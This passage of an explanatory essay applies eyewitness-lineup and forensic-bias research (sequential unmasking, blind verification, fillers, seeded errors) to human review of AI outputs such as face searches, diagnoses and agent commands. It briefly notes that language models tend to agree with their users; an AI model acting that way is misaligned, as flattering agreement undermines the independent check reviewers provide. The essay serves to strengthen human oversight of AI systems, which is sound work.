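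In the 2023 paper, Thompson estimated how this could affect verdicts, using a simplified legal system in which a witness and a fingerprint examiner together decide each case. The witness identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. If the examiner's thresholds drop by one standard deviation from about their usual level, the system convicts 74% of guilty suspects instead of 62%, but also 6.3% of innocent suspects instead of 1.6%.

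Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what share of suspects are guilty. Thompson gave each correct verdict 1 point, each wrongful acquittal −1 and each wrongful conviction −10. When 10% of suspects were guilty, the lower thresholds reduced the total from 77 to 33. When 90% were guilty, they raised it from 31 to 47. Context can therefore improve overall results, as its supporters argue, but it puts innocent suspects at greater risk in both situations.

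Thompson's main practical objection is that examiners learn about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, so they can't tell how strong the case is. A reviewer is in a similar position if the screen shows an AI's answer but not how often the AI is wrong in such cases.

One person may also influence the next. *Contextual bias and cross contamination in the forensic sciences* describes a "biasing snowball effect", in which analysts learn irrelevant facts about a case and other witnesses then learn the analysts' opinions. Lawyers may later present the analysts' opinions and the witnesses' testimony to a court as separate evidence.

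AI systems can join this chain, because context influences them too. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, researchers asked AI models to diagnose patients from medical images. The models were right in 10.6% of 1,260 attempts without any information about the patient and in 24.0% with it. But they often based the diagnosis on the patient's symptoms or age without mentioning anything specific in the image. A doctor who combines such an answer with the patient's symptoms will count the symptoms twice. Newer models may be far more accurate than those in the study, such as ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, but the double counting would remain if they still relied on the symptoms.

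### A list made only of suspects

Before a lineup, the police already suspect someone, ideally for reasons they have recorded, whereas in a face search people become suspects by appearing in the results. A candidate list also has no fillers (people known to be innocent), so a reviewer's mistakes are more dangerous than a witness's.

In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, 110 of 149 people picked one of the lookalikes in one task and 84 of 148 did so in the other. If 110 people had picked someone from a fair six-person lineup that did not include the culprit, about 18 would have picked the suspect. The police would have recognised the other 92 picks as mistakes, whereas all 110 picks from the candidate list would have looked like possible successes.

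Professional examiners face the same problem. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which examiners made errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches, even though the images were better than those police usually have.

Many AI suggestions, such as a draft report, a diagnosis or a request to run a command, give the reviewer one option to accept or reject instead of a list. This is closer to a showup than to a lineup. A reviewer who approves without thinking will approve every wrong answer.

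### One test or thousands of cases

A witness usually has one chance to identify a culprit, and nobody can work out a witness's error rate from one answer. In the laboratory and police studies that Wixted and Mickes compared, highly confident identifications were about 97% correct when half of the lineups contained the culprit. This is a group average, and a particular witness may be much more or less accurate.

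Unlike a witness, a reviewer may handle thousands of cases, so an organisation can measure how often that person accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. The reviewer can also learn when the AI tends to fail, but only if someone tells them which answers were wrong. If an AI is right in 970 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer later learns the truth in one case in ten, they will hear about only three of the 30 mistakes on average, which is too few to reveal a pattern. A badly designed screen can also mislead every reviewer who uses it, whereas an officer's careless hint spoils one lineup.

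Most experiments do not measure how people change with practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 took into account that people's behaviour may change with repeated use.

They distinguish four effects. Suppose a hospital has used an AI for a year. Today, doctors who have never used it are right 70% of the time without it, and similar doctors using it for the first time are right 80% of the time. Doctors who have used it all year are right 74% of the time with it, but would be right 66% of the time if the hospital took it away today.

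| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use today, against never having used it | 80 − 70 = +10 points |
| Habituation | A year of use, against first use today | 74 − 80 = −6 points |
| Global | A year of use, against never having used it | 74 − 70 = +4 points |
| Skilling | Losing it after a year, against never having used it | 66 − 70 = −4 points |

A one-session experiment mainly measures the immediate effect. In this example, it would show a gain of 10 points, although the lasting gain is only 4, and it would not detect the loss of skill. Such an experiment can also understate the lasting gain if an AI confuses people at first but helps them once they understand it.

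These measurements do not explain why people change. The habituation effect of −6 could mean that doctors have begun to accept whatever the AI suggests, or that they have grown tired of its alerts and ignore them. The two problems need opposite remedies, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people as well.

A longer experiment can still give the wrong answer if it shows each person the AI's advice in a random half of cases. People get less exposure to the AI than they would in normal use, and their experience with it may affect how they judge cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. This design needs many participants. They support it with mathematics and simulations but have not yet used it in a real trial.

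The one-session experiments in face matching and text review are therefore good evidence that an AI suggestion can change people's judgments soon after they start using the AI, but weak evidence about how large the effect will be after a year. It is even uncertain whether the effect grows or shrinks with use. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on, but other research that Wang and Baiocchi cite found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make early mistakes.

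### When should a lineup safeguard transfer?

To decide whether a lineup safeguard should transfer, we can start by checking whether the harm it prevents can also occur in the review. The rule against repeating a lineup exists because the first test changes the witness's memory. Two photographs do not change, so the rule is no reason to stop a fresh reviewer from comparing them again. It is a reason for caution when an officer has to recall an event after reading an AI's account of it.

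If the harm can occur, the next step is to find out who will use the reviewer's answer. If someone may treat it as separate support for the AI's answer, as the detective did in the laptop case, the reviewer must reach it without seeing the AI's answer. This holds even if it makes the reviewer less accurate, because the AI's answer can be taken into account later. An organisation that calls human review a second opinion has committed itself to keeping the AI's answer from the reviewer until then.

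If the reviewer makes the final decision and nobody will later count the AI's answer a second time, the only aim is to make the best decision. Reviewers should then adopt an eyewitness safeguard that withholds the AI's answer only if it prevents more mistakes than it causes, in trials long enough for them to get used to the system.

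## Does judging first and seeing the AI's answer second help?

If a reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's, the organisation gets an independent second opinion. It is less certain that the reviewer's final decision also improves, because people who have committed to an answer may resist good advice as well as bad. Forensic scientists have the most developed procedure for working in this order, though researchers dispute how well it protects the person who follows it.

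### Sequential unmasking

Sequential unmasking is a procedure that reveals information in a fixed order and records the judgment made at each step. A fingerprint examiner who follows it first sees only the mark from the crime scene, and notes its features and how sure they are of each one. Gibb and Riemen mention a four-colour code for recording this confidence. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two. The examiner may revise the first analysis but has to record what changed and why. The original version of the procedure also restricts which changes are allowed, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*.

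The FBI's wrong fingerprint match of Brandon Mayfield shows what can happen when examiners don't first judge the evidence on its own. According to *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022), the examiners compared Mayfield's prints with the unidentified mark without first analysing each separately. They knew he was on an FBI watch list, and the examiners who verified the match knew what the first examiner had concluded.

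In 2021 Itiel Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka extended the procedure to decisions that involve no comparison, such as autopsies. The examiner or the laboratory decides in advance which information to use and in what order, based on three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information might push someone towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. The examiner starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, and never sees irrelevant information.

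*Operation makalu air crash* gives examples of the order in which experts should see evidence when they identify crash victims from their teeth. A photograph of the teeth should come before a dental chart because the photograph is more objective. Records of fillings and crowns should come before a history of gum disease because they are more relevant.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues also designed a worksheet for laboratories. As CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) explains, the user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and describes how to limit any harm it might do. The table shows some of the researchers' own ratings. They rate subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance, so a high number always indicates a concern. The last column applies the procedure to a face search.

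| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When a face reviewer would see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | First, alone |
| The suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 | After recording an analysis of the first item |
| Rankings and other output from a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 | After recording a comparison, if at all |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 | Never |
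| The suspect's background, such as a criminal record | 4 | 4 | 5 | Never |

The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, though experiments informed them. Quigley-McBride and colleagues think their rating for fingerprint searches probably applies to other forensic software, but say nobody has tested this.

### The laptop case, one step at a time

In the laptop case, the reviewer would first see only the camera still and record that the jaw is clear, the ears are blurred and the area around the eyes is too dark to use. The reviewer would then see the licence photograph and the year it was taken, but not the man's name, his criminal record or the software's score. The reviewer compares the faces and records "inconclusive", with a 55% chance that they show the same man. After the reviewer saves this answer, the score of 98 appears. The reviewer changes the answer to "probably the same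 man", raises the figure to 80% and has to give a reason, which can honestly only be the score because nothing else is new.

A detective who reads this file can see that the reviewer's own comparison added almost nothing. The score in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 20, and an inconclusive comparison has a ratio of about 1, so odds of 1 to 100 become 1 to 5. If the reviewer had recorded a confident match before seeing the score, the detective could have counted both findings, which would have raised the odds to 2 to 1.

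This benefit remains even if the score sways the reviewer. The organisation can treat the first answer as evidence and the second as the reviewer's best overall judgment. A radiologist could do the same by marking and saving suspicious areas on a scan before the software's marks appear.

The AI may still have some influence on a reviewer's first answer, because people's confidence can move closer to an AI's over many questions, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers who know they will see the AI's answer may also put less effort into their own.

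### Does a recorded judgment withstand what comes next?

Recent experiments suggest that showing people biasing information later reduces bias much less than leaving it out. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most with no experience of such work, to assess the risk that a man convicted of rape would reoffend. None of the information came from an AI. Participants filled in a standard scale based on the man's age and criminal history and learned that the correct result put his risk below average. They then said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same.

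Some participants also read facts that the scale does not use, such as the man's lack of empathy for the victim.

| When participants read the irrelevant facts | Share who departed from the score |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before filling in the scale | 76% |
| After filling in the scale | 72% |

Almost everyone who departed from the score went above it. The results were about 7.5 times as likely if the order made no difference as they were if reading the facts later had helped. Excluding participants who filled in the scale incorrectly lowered this figure to 2.75, which is weak evidence either way.

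*Blind to the Truth?* reports a similar result from 467 people who judged whether a victim's statement was credible. They scored the statement on four criteria and then gave an overall judgment. Background information about the case did not affect the scores, but it strongly biased the overall judgment, even when participants read it after scoring.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected to the first experiment, arguing that the expanded procedure excludes irrelevant facts rather than just delaying them. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that psychologists who assess offenders often have no clear rule for what is irrelevant. They accept that researchers still need to test other parts of the procedure, such as documenting each change.

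Both experiments may also understate the effect of a recorded judgment. A reviewer who has written "inconclusive" has a verdict to defend, but the participants had only filled in a form, without reaching a verdict, when the new facts arrived.

But people also abandon verdicts they have already recorded. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants decided how someone with a single gunshot wound had died. They drew conclusions from the autopsy, then changed them to fit other information about the case. They may have been right to, since the autopsy contributed relatively little to the decision in these cases. An AI's answer can be persuasive for equally good reasons, so we should expect many reviewers to move towards it even if they judge first.

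### When the AI answers second

To judge whether the order helps, we need to count two kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Making people agree with the AI less often will usually reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance.

Most experiments on AI advice cannot show how the order affects people's judgments. In many of them, participants make a judgment, receive new information and judge again. *First Impressions* (2026) also uses this design to study AI summaries in online shopping. The design measures how much people change their judgments, but everyone judges first. The tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues also had no group that saw the AI's answer first. Testing the effect of order requires a second group that sees the AI's answer from the start.

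In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others saw them only after making a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They did not take longer.

The study had only 19 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But the pattern suggests that judging first made the radiologists more resistant to the AI's advice in general, not better at telling good advice from bad.

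Whether this kind of resistance helps depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose reviewers who see the AI's yes-or-no answer right away accept 95% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, while reviewers who judge first accept 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

| How often the AI is right | Final accuracy, AI's answer shown at once | Final accuracy, reviewer judges first |
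|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 74% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 86% |

On these figures, judging first improves final decisions if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. Above that, the correct answers that reviewers reject outnumber the extra mistakes they catch. An organisation with a very accurate AI may still want reviewers to judge first, so that it can investigate disagreements.

Investigating disagreements with the AI should not be left to the reviewer. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Software that records both answers could send such cases to a colleague automatically.

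### Do people cling to their first answer?

Witnesses who pick someone from a lineup once tend to pick the same person again, so lineup researchers have a reason to expect reviewers to cling to their first answers. The earlier experiments on AI advice found that confident reviewers also tend to keep their answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found this even after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right, so the accuracy of confident people's answers doesn't fully explain it. But participants in the experiment with recorded medical advice often changed their diagnosis when the AI contradicted them.

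None of these results shows that recording an answer causes people to keep it. Someone who is sure of an answer might reject the AI's advice without writing anything down. Researchers could test this by asking some people to save a first answer and others only to look at the material for the same length of time before the AI's answer appears. If both groups then switched to the AI's answer equally often, recording an answer would not explain why people keep it.

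A record of reviewers' first judgments is useful even if they are easily swayed, because it shows that they were. Stewart and Kukucka say that revealing a face-search score after a recorded decision would not necessarily prevent bias, but would make its possible influence more transparent. Rosbach and colleagues needed pathologists' earlier estimates to count the correct ones they later abandoned. An organisation could use such records to find out whether its reviewers more often change right answers to wrong ones or wrong answers to right ones.

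### Hidden scores and shuffled lists

A reviewer of a face or fingerprint search needs to see the candidates, but not their scores and ranks. Stewart and Kukucka's most cautious proposal is to permanently hide the scores and any personal details, and to show the candidates in random order. Their alternative is to reveal the scores after the reviewer has recorded a decision.

The evidence for shuffling is indirect. Dror's fingerprint experiment showed that a candidate's position influences examiners, but it did not compare a police department that shuffles its lists with one that does not. When Gibb and Riemen described the Dutch national police's fingerprint system in 2023, the force had already removed names from its candidate lists but was still considering whether to remove the scores and shuffle the candidates. Gibb and Riemen called for more research before it made those changes.

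One reason to be cautious about shuffling the candidates is that their rank is informative. Gibb and Riemen give the example of a system that puts the right print first in 95% of successful searches. An examiner who works down the list will usually find it at the first comparison. If the software shuffles a list of 20, the examiner will need 10.5 comparisons on average to reach it. In return for the extra work, lower candidates get proper attention, which an examiner who expects the answer at the top may not give them.

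This drawback is smaller if the rules already require examiners to compare every candidate, but larger if they are short of time, because an examiner who stops after five comparisons will now miss the right print in three out of four searches.

Permanently hiding the score can also keep reviewers from learning that the system rated a case as borderline. Showing them the score after their first answer avoids this problem. Alternatively, only the person who combines the evidence could see the score, and could then weigh it against a judgment it did not influence.

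Neither measure hides the most important suggestion, that the software chose these faces. A reviewer who sees three unlabelled candidates still knows that the software rated each one as similar to the probe image.

### A second reviewer who knows neither answer

Many organisations have a second person check important decisions. The check is much weaker than it looks if the second reviewer isn't blind, that is, if they know what the first reviewer concluded. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite studies in which verifiers who knew a colleague's conclusion tended to agree with it, so their opinions were not independent corroboration.

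At least one court has acted on this difference. *Biased and Biasing* describes an April 2024 ruling by a circuit court in Multnomah County, Oregon, about a firearms examination. The court barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that a second examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions, because the second examiner had known what those conclusions were.

Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second is not enough when both have seen the AI's answer, because the AI's answer may lead them to agree even if they never spoke to each other. In the earlier laptop example, a reviewer working without the score confirmed 90 of 100 true matches and 9 of 100 false ones, while a reviewer partly influenced by it confirmed 96 and 48. The table shows how often two reviewers would both confirm a match at these rates, assuming that their mistakes are otherwise independent.

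| What the two reviewers know | True matches both confirm | False matches both confirm | Likelihood ratio of their agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the score nor each other's answer | 81 of 100 | about 1 of 100 | 100 |
| The score, but not each other's answer | 92 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 4 |
| The score, and the second reviewer copies the first | 96 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 2 |

The second row is probably too generous, because if a high score makes a pair of faces convincing to one reviewer, the pair is likely to convince the other too. The blind review in the first row also creates extra work, because the two reviewers fail to agree on 19 of 100 true matches and somebody has to resolve those cases.

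The Dutch police workflow gives an idea of the staffing this takes, as it can involve eight examiners for a single mark. One examiner launches the search and another reviews the results. If the second reports a match, two more examiners each analyse the mark before the system shows them the suggested print, and neither can open the other's work. If they disagree, three more examiners can study the mark separately and then discuss it. If they can't agree either, the most cautious conclusion stands. The police often skip the last stage because other fingerprints have already identified the same person.

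Even this procedure may not be fully blind. The two verifying examiners receive a mark only after a colleague has reported a match, so if they know the workflow, they can infer the colleague's conclusion. Sending some pairs that the colleague judged not to match through the same queue would remove that clue.

A review screen can give away the AI's answer through a highlighted area, a preselected button or the order of a list, much as an officer's facial expression can give away the suspect in a lineup. To make the review double-blind, the organisation has to keep the AI's answer from the reviewer and from anyone who prepares the file or talks to the reviewer. The screen must also look the same whatever the AI concluded. If the AI is a language model, it should not see the reviewer's answer either, because such models tend to agree with their users.

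Reviewers can easily judge first when the AI classifies something they would have examined anyway, such as a scan. This is harder with a candidate list, because the list itself shows the AI's answer. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, for example because they had died before the crime, so that the reviewer doesn't know which faces the software proposed. Forensic researchers have tested a similar idea, the evidence lineup, in which an examiner compares a mark with several prints instead of only the suspect's. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the lineup's biasing power at 2, compared with 4 for the usual comparison, because examiners become more cautious about declaring a match.

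### Costs, and work that nobody can judge first

Sequential unmasking requires somebody to decide what the reviewer may see and when. A forensic laboratory may need a case manager who reads the file first and removes irrelevant facts. AI review can be simpler, because software can withhold the AI's answer until the reviewer saves their own. The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* lost no time by deciding first, but they had to read every X-ray anyway. If an organisation introduced AI so that people would not have to examine every item, asking them to judge first brings back most of that work.

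CSAFE considers the expanded procedure effective at any point in an analyst's work. Starting late may still help analysts notice what could have influenced them and prevent further exposure. But a reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer cannot judge the same item independently, so the organisation needs a reviewer who has not seen it.

In some work, such as approving an agent's commands, the reviewer has nothing to judge until the AI proposes one. The reviewer can still write down beforehand which files the task should change and who should receive the results, then compare the command with that list. The list would need to be specific, since the general rules people set in Yan's study mostly just told the agent to ask.

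Judging first is hardest with a long AI-written draft, because judging all of it independently would mean writing a second draft. The reviewer can instead record the most important parts before reading it. A police officer could dictate a short account of what they saw and why they stopped someone before opening the AI's report. An editor could list a paper's main findings before reading a summary of it. These notes will not cover everything in the draft, but they preserve what the person knew or thought before reading it.

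Another option is to check a random sample independently. If a draft contains 200 facts, a colleague or a program could choose 20 of them, and the reviewer could look those up in the source before seeing what the draft says. This gives a fair estimate of how reliable the draft is, but it will not find every mistake. If 10 of the 200 facts are wrong, a sample of 20 will miss all of them about a third of the time.

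## Do warnings, training and planted errors keep reviewers alert?

Organisations that can't hide the AI's answer from reviewers often warn them that it may be wrong. Eyewitness research gives some reason to expect this to help. Telling witnesses that the culprit may or may not be in the lineup roughly halved the share who picked someone when he was absent. But that instruction corrects the false belief that one of the faces must be right, whereas many reviewers of AI output already know it contains mistakes.

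### Warnings and "none of these"

For a face search, the closest equivalent is a reminder that the person in the probe image may not be on the candidate list, along with a "none of these" button. Stewart and Kukucka recommend the reminder. The button is not enough by itself, since all their participants had it and most still picked a lookalike. Without a group that lacked the button, we can't tell how many mistakes it prevented.

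Rejecting every candidate should also take no more effort than accepting one. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong figures if they had to type a correction for each figure they rejected.

The psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute have tested a more general warning. Their earlier paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), suggested why reviewers might need one. Participants did a simulated medical task with an AI that kept making the same mistake. They copied the mistake and kept making it after the AI was removed.

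The follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), describes three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested labels for the first 60 samples, and participants judged the last 25 without it. The AI mislabelled 10 of the 60, always those with one particular 60–40 split of colours.

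In the first experiment, some participants were told how often the AI was right or wrong. The other two used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misjudged the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
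| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

The general warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment. In the third, it made no significant difference while the AI was on, and people who received the warning still made eight times as many of these errors as people who worked alone.

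Vicente and Matute conclude that, in the third experiment, the warning still protected people after the AI was removed. They conclude this because the unwarned group still did significantly worse than the group that never had the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how long a warning works. Participants read it once, and the second and third experiments took about 14 and 13 minutes on average. A reviewer who sees the same warning every morning for a year may stop reading it.

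More than 80% of the people who used the AI in the third experiment said they had noticed mistakes. On average, they estimated that it was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true figure of 16.7%. So people can know fairly accurately how often an AI is wrong and still follow its mistakes. A general warning mostly repeats what they already know and doesn't help them work out which answers to doubt.

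### Accuracy figures and explanations

An accuracy figure has the same weakness. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a reviewer responds by rejecting one answer in five at random. The reviewer will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, compared with 80% for someone who accepts everything. The figure improves decisions only if the reviewer can tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

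The wording may matter too. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the AI's errors over its accuracy, because only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure. This held only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples, and the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies they cite had mixed results. Lacson and colleagues found that the wording changed how people used a diagnostic aid, but Kim and Song found that either wording made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

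A more specific warning might work better. In these experiments, the AI was wrong about every sample with one mix of colours and right about all the others. A warning to check samples with that mix more carefully would have directed participants to the mistakes, but no group received one. A face-search screen could show how often the software fails on images as blurred as the one being searched, if the organisation had measured it.

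Explanations are meant to let reviewers judge each answer on its merits. According to Vicente and Matute's review, the results are mixed, and some studies found that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. One likely reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer sound better. Fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study did better when they saw only search results and quotations.

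### Training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

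Doctors given the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases must have been about 28 points lower.

The course did not make doctors immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but we can't tell because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group that worked without the AI, so some of the gap may come from one group missing out on good advice rather than from the bad advice doing harm.

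Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits of training people to compare faces as small and inconsistent. Many reviewers get no training. Across seven US government agencies, untrained users ran nearly 60,000 face searches.

Haddara and Rahnev (2022) found that telling people after every answer whether they were right reduced bias in their visual judgments and confidence, but did not make them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Such feedback could help a reviewer who says "match" too readily, but not one who can't see the difference between two faces.

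Practice with an AI's failures may keep reviewers more alert than a lecture about them. In some studies, people relied less on an AI after seeing it make early mistakes, though they may then reject good advice too.

### What fillers measure

Fillers protect innocent suspects and also let the police see how often witnesses make mistakes. If 24 of 100 witnesses pick someone from a fair six-person lineup without the culprit, about 4 will pick the innocent suspect and about 20 will pick fillers. The police know that those 20 picks are mistakes.

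In real cases the police don't know which lineups lack the culprit, but they can use filler picks to set a rough upper limit on how many innocent suspects witnesses have picked. When the culprit is absent, witnesses pick on average five fillers for every innocent suspect. If witnesses have picked fillers in 100 of a department's lineups, they have probably picked innocent suspects in no more than about 20. The true number should be lower, because some filler picks come from lineups that included the culprit.

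The filler-control method, also called the evidence lineup, applies this idea to forensic comparison. The examiner does not know which sample is the suspect's, so if they choose a filler, the laboratory discovers a mistake in a real case.

### Fillers in face matching

Yuen (2024), in *Face Matching Lineups*, tested the method on 541 students. Each made 28 comparisons between a slightly blurred image from a staged crime video and police-style photographs. In half of the comparisons they saw one photograph, and in the other half they saw six and could say that none matched. The photographs included the culprit half of the time.

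The target-absent lineups had no designated innocent suspect, so Yuen estimated how often participants would have picked one. Participants picked someone in 59% of these lineups. If all six faces were equally tempting, an innocent suspect would be picked in a sixth of those cases, or about 10% of all target-absent lineups. But participants' choices clustered on certain faces, and on average only about three of the six were plausible. If the suspect was one of those, the estimate rises to 23%. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a pick, which is the second column divided by the third.

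| What participants saw | Picked the culprit | Picked an innocent suspect | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 83% | 20% | 4.2 |
| Six, all equally plausible | 65% | 10% | 6.5 |
| Six, with the suspect among the plausible ones | 65% | 23% | 2.8 |
| Six, all of them suspects | 65% | 59% | 1.1 |

The lineup therefore gave stronger evidence than the single photograph only if we assume it was perfectly fair, and even then participants identified fewer culprits. These lineups were not perfectly fair, although research assistants had chosen fillers who matched the culprit's description and general appearance. The last row shows results for a list with no fillers, as in a police face search.

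Adding more fillers does not solve the problem if they are unconvincing. Wetmore and colleagues simulated lineups in which an innocent suspect resembled the culprit more than the fillers did. When the fillers were poor or only fair matches for the culprit, the number of fillers made no difference.

A test with unconvincing fillers also makes the person or system taking it look better. Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, tested the face recognition system FaceNet on six-person lineups of computer-generated faces. The same system found the right person 75.5% of the time when the fillers were the most similar faces available and 94.9% of the time when they were less similar.

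Convincing fillers are hardest to find for a suspect who came from a face search, because the software has already picked a close lookalike. Yuen reports Gary Wells's suggestion to run the same probe image through a system in another place, which should return lookalikes who were elsewhere during the crime. Nobody has yet shown that this works.

Fillers also make it harder to clear people. Participants correctly rejected 80% of innocent suspects shown alone, but correctly said "none" for only 41% of lineups without the culprit. Highly confident rejections were right 92% of the time with one photograph and 78% with six. Yuen then asked how sure participants were that each unpicked face was not the culprit's. Highly confident answers to this question were right 86% of the time, so asking it can recover some of the lost information.

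### Fillers in fingerprint comparison

Supporters of the filler-control method expected it to make examiners less overconfident, because examiners would learn of their mistake whenever they chose a filler. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested this with 347 undergraduates and 105 forensic science students. Participants compared eight crime-scene prints either with a suspect's print alone or with the suspect's print and three fillers. They were notified by a message whenever they chose a filler.

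| Participants and method | Matched a guilty suspect | Matched an innocent suspect | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, suspect's print alone | 68% | 36% | 1.9 |
| Undergraduates, with fillers | 38% | 13% | 2.9 |
| Forensic students, suspect's print alone | 67% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Forensic students, with fillers | 45% | 10% | 4.6 |

A match to the suspect was stronger evidence with fillers, but participants missed many more true matches. With fillers, their confidence in the matches they declared also exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points in both groups. Without fillers, confidence roughly matched accuracy among the undergraduates and was 5 points below it among the forensic students. Participants chose a filler in about half of the trials, but being corrected did not bring their confidence closer to their accuracy over time.

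Rath and colleagues suggest that fillers made the task harder, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks. Much of this overconfidence came from matches to fillers, which would do little damage in a real laboratory because the laboratory would know they were wrong. When undergraduates were more than 90% confident that the suspect's print matched, they were right 93% of the time with fillers and 75% without.

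Professional examiners might do better than students, and they can also answer "inconclusive", an option these participants didn't have. But the experiment gives no evidence that occasional corrections are enough to make people's confidence accurate.

### From fillers to seeded errors

Reviewers often see one AI answer at a time, so fillers can't be shown alongside it. An organisation can instead mix known mistakes, called seeded errors, in with the AI's real outputs over days or weeks and count how many the reviewers catch.

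Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted threats. In a technique called threat image projection, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Once the screener has responded or let the bag through, a message appears saying that the threat was fictional. Anthropic ran a similar test by planting dangerous commands among Claude Code's permission requests.

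Rath and colleagues describe a related proposal for forensic laboratories that avoids the extra difficulty of fillers. A go-between gives the examiner two separate pairs of prints, one from the case and one mock, without saying which is which. The laboratory knows whether the mock pair matches, so it can check the examiner's answer for that pair. Nobody has tested the proposal yet.

The mock pair sometimes matches, which is important because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. An organisation therefore also has to measure how often reviewers reject outputs it knows to be correct.

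Planted errors can help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and also find 24 real errors in the same outputs. If they are equally good at catching both kinds, the outputs contained about 24 / 0.8 = 30 real errors, and the reviewers missed about six.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

If a reviewer misses a share p of errors, the chance of catching all of n planted errors is (1 − p)^n. When a reviewer does catch them all, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

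A reviewer who catches all 60 seeded errors has shown, at about 95% confidence, a miss rate under 5%, since someone who missed 5% would get a perfect score only 4.6% of the time. To show a miss rate under 1% at the same confidence, a reviewer would have to catch all of 300 seeded errors. A perfect score on 20 is still consistent with a miss rate of almost 14%.

A reviewer who misses one seeded error needs a test with about 93 seeded errors, instead of 60, to show a miss rate under 5%.

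Someone who reviews 100 outputs a day, one of which is a seeded error, would need 12 working weeks to reach 60 seeded errors and more than a year to reach 300. An organisation can get there faster by combining its reviewers' results, but the bound then applies to the group's average. If twenty reviewers each catch three seeded errors, we learn that the group is good on average but almost nothing about any one reviewer.

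### When seeded errors mislead

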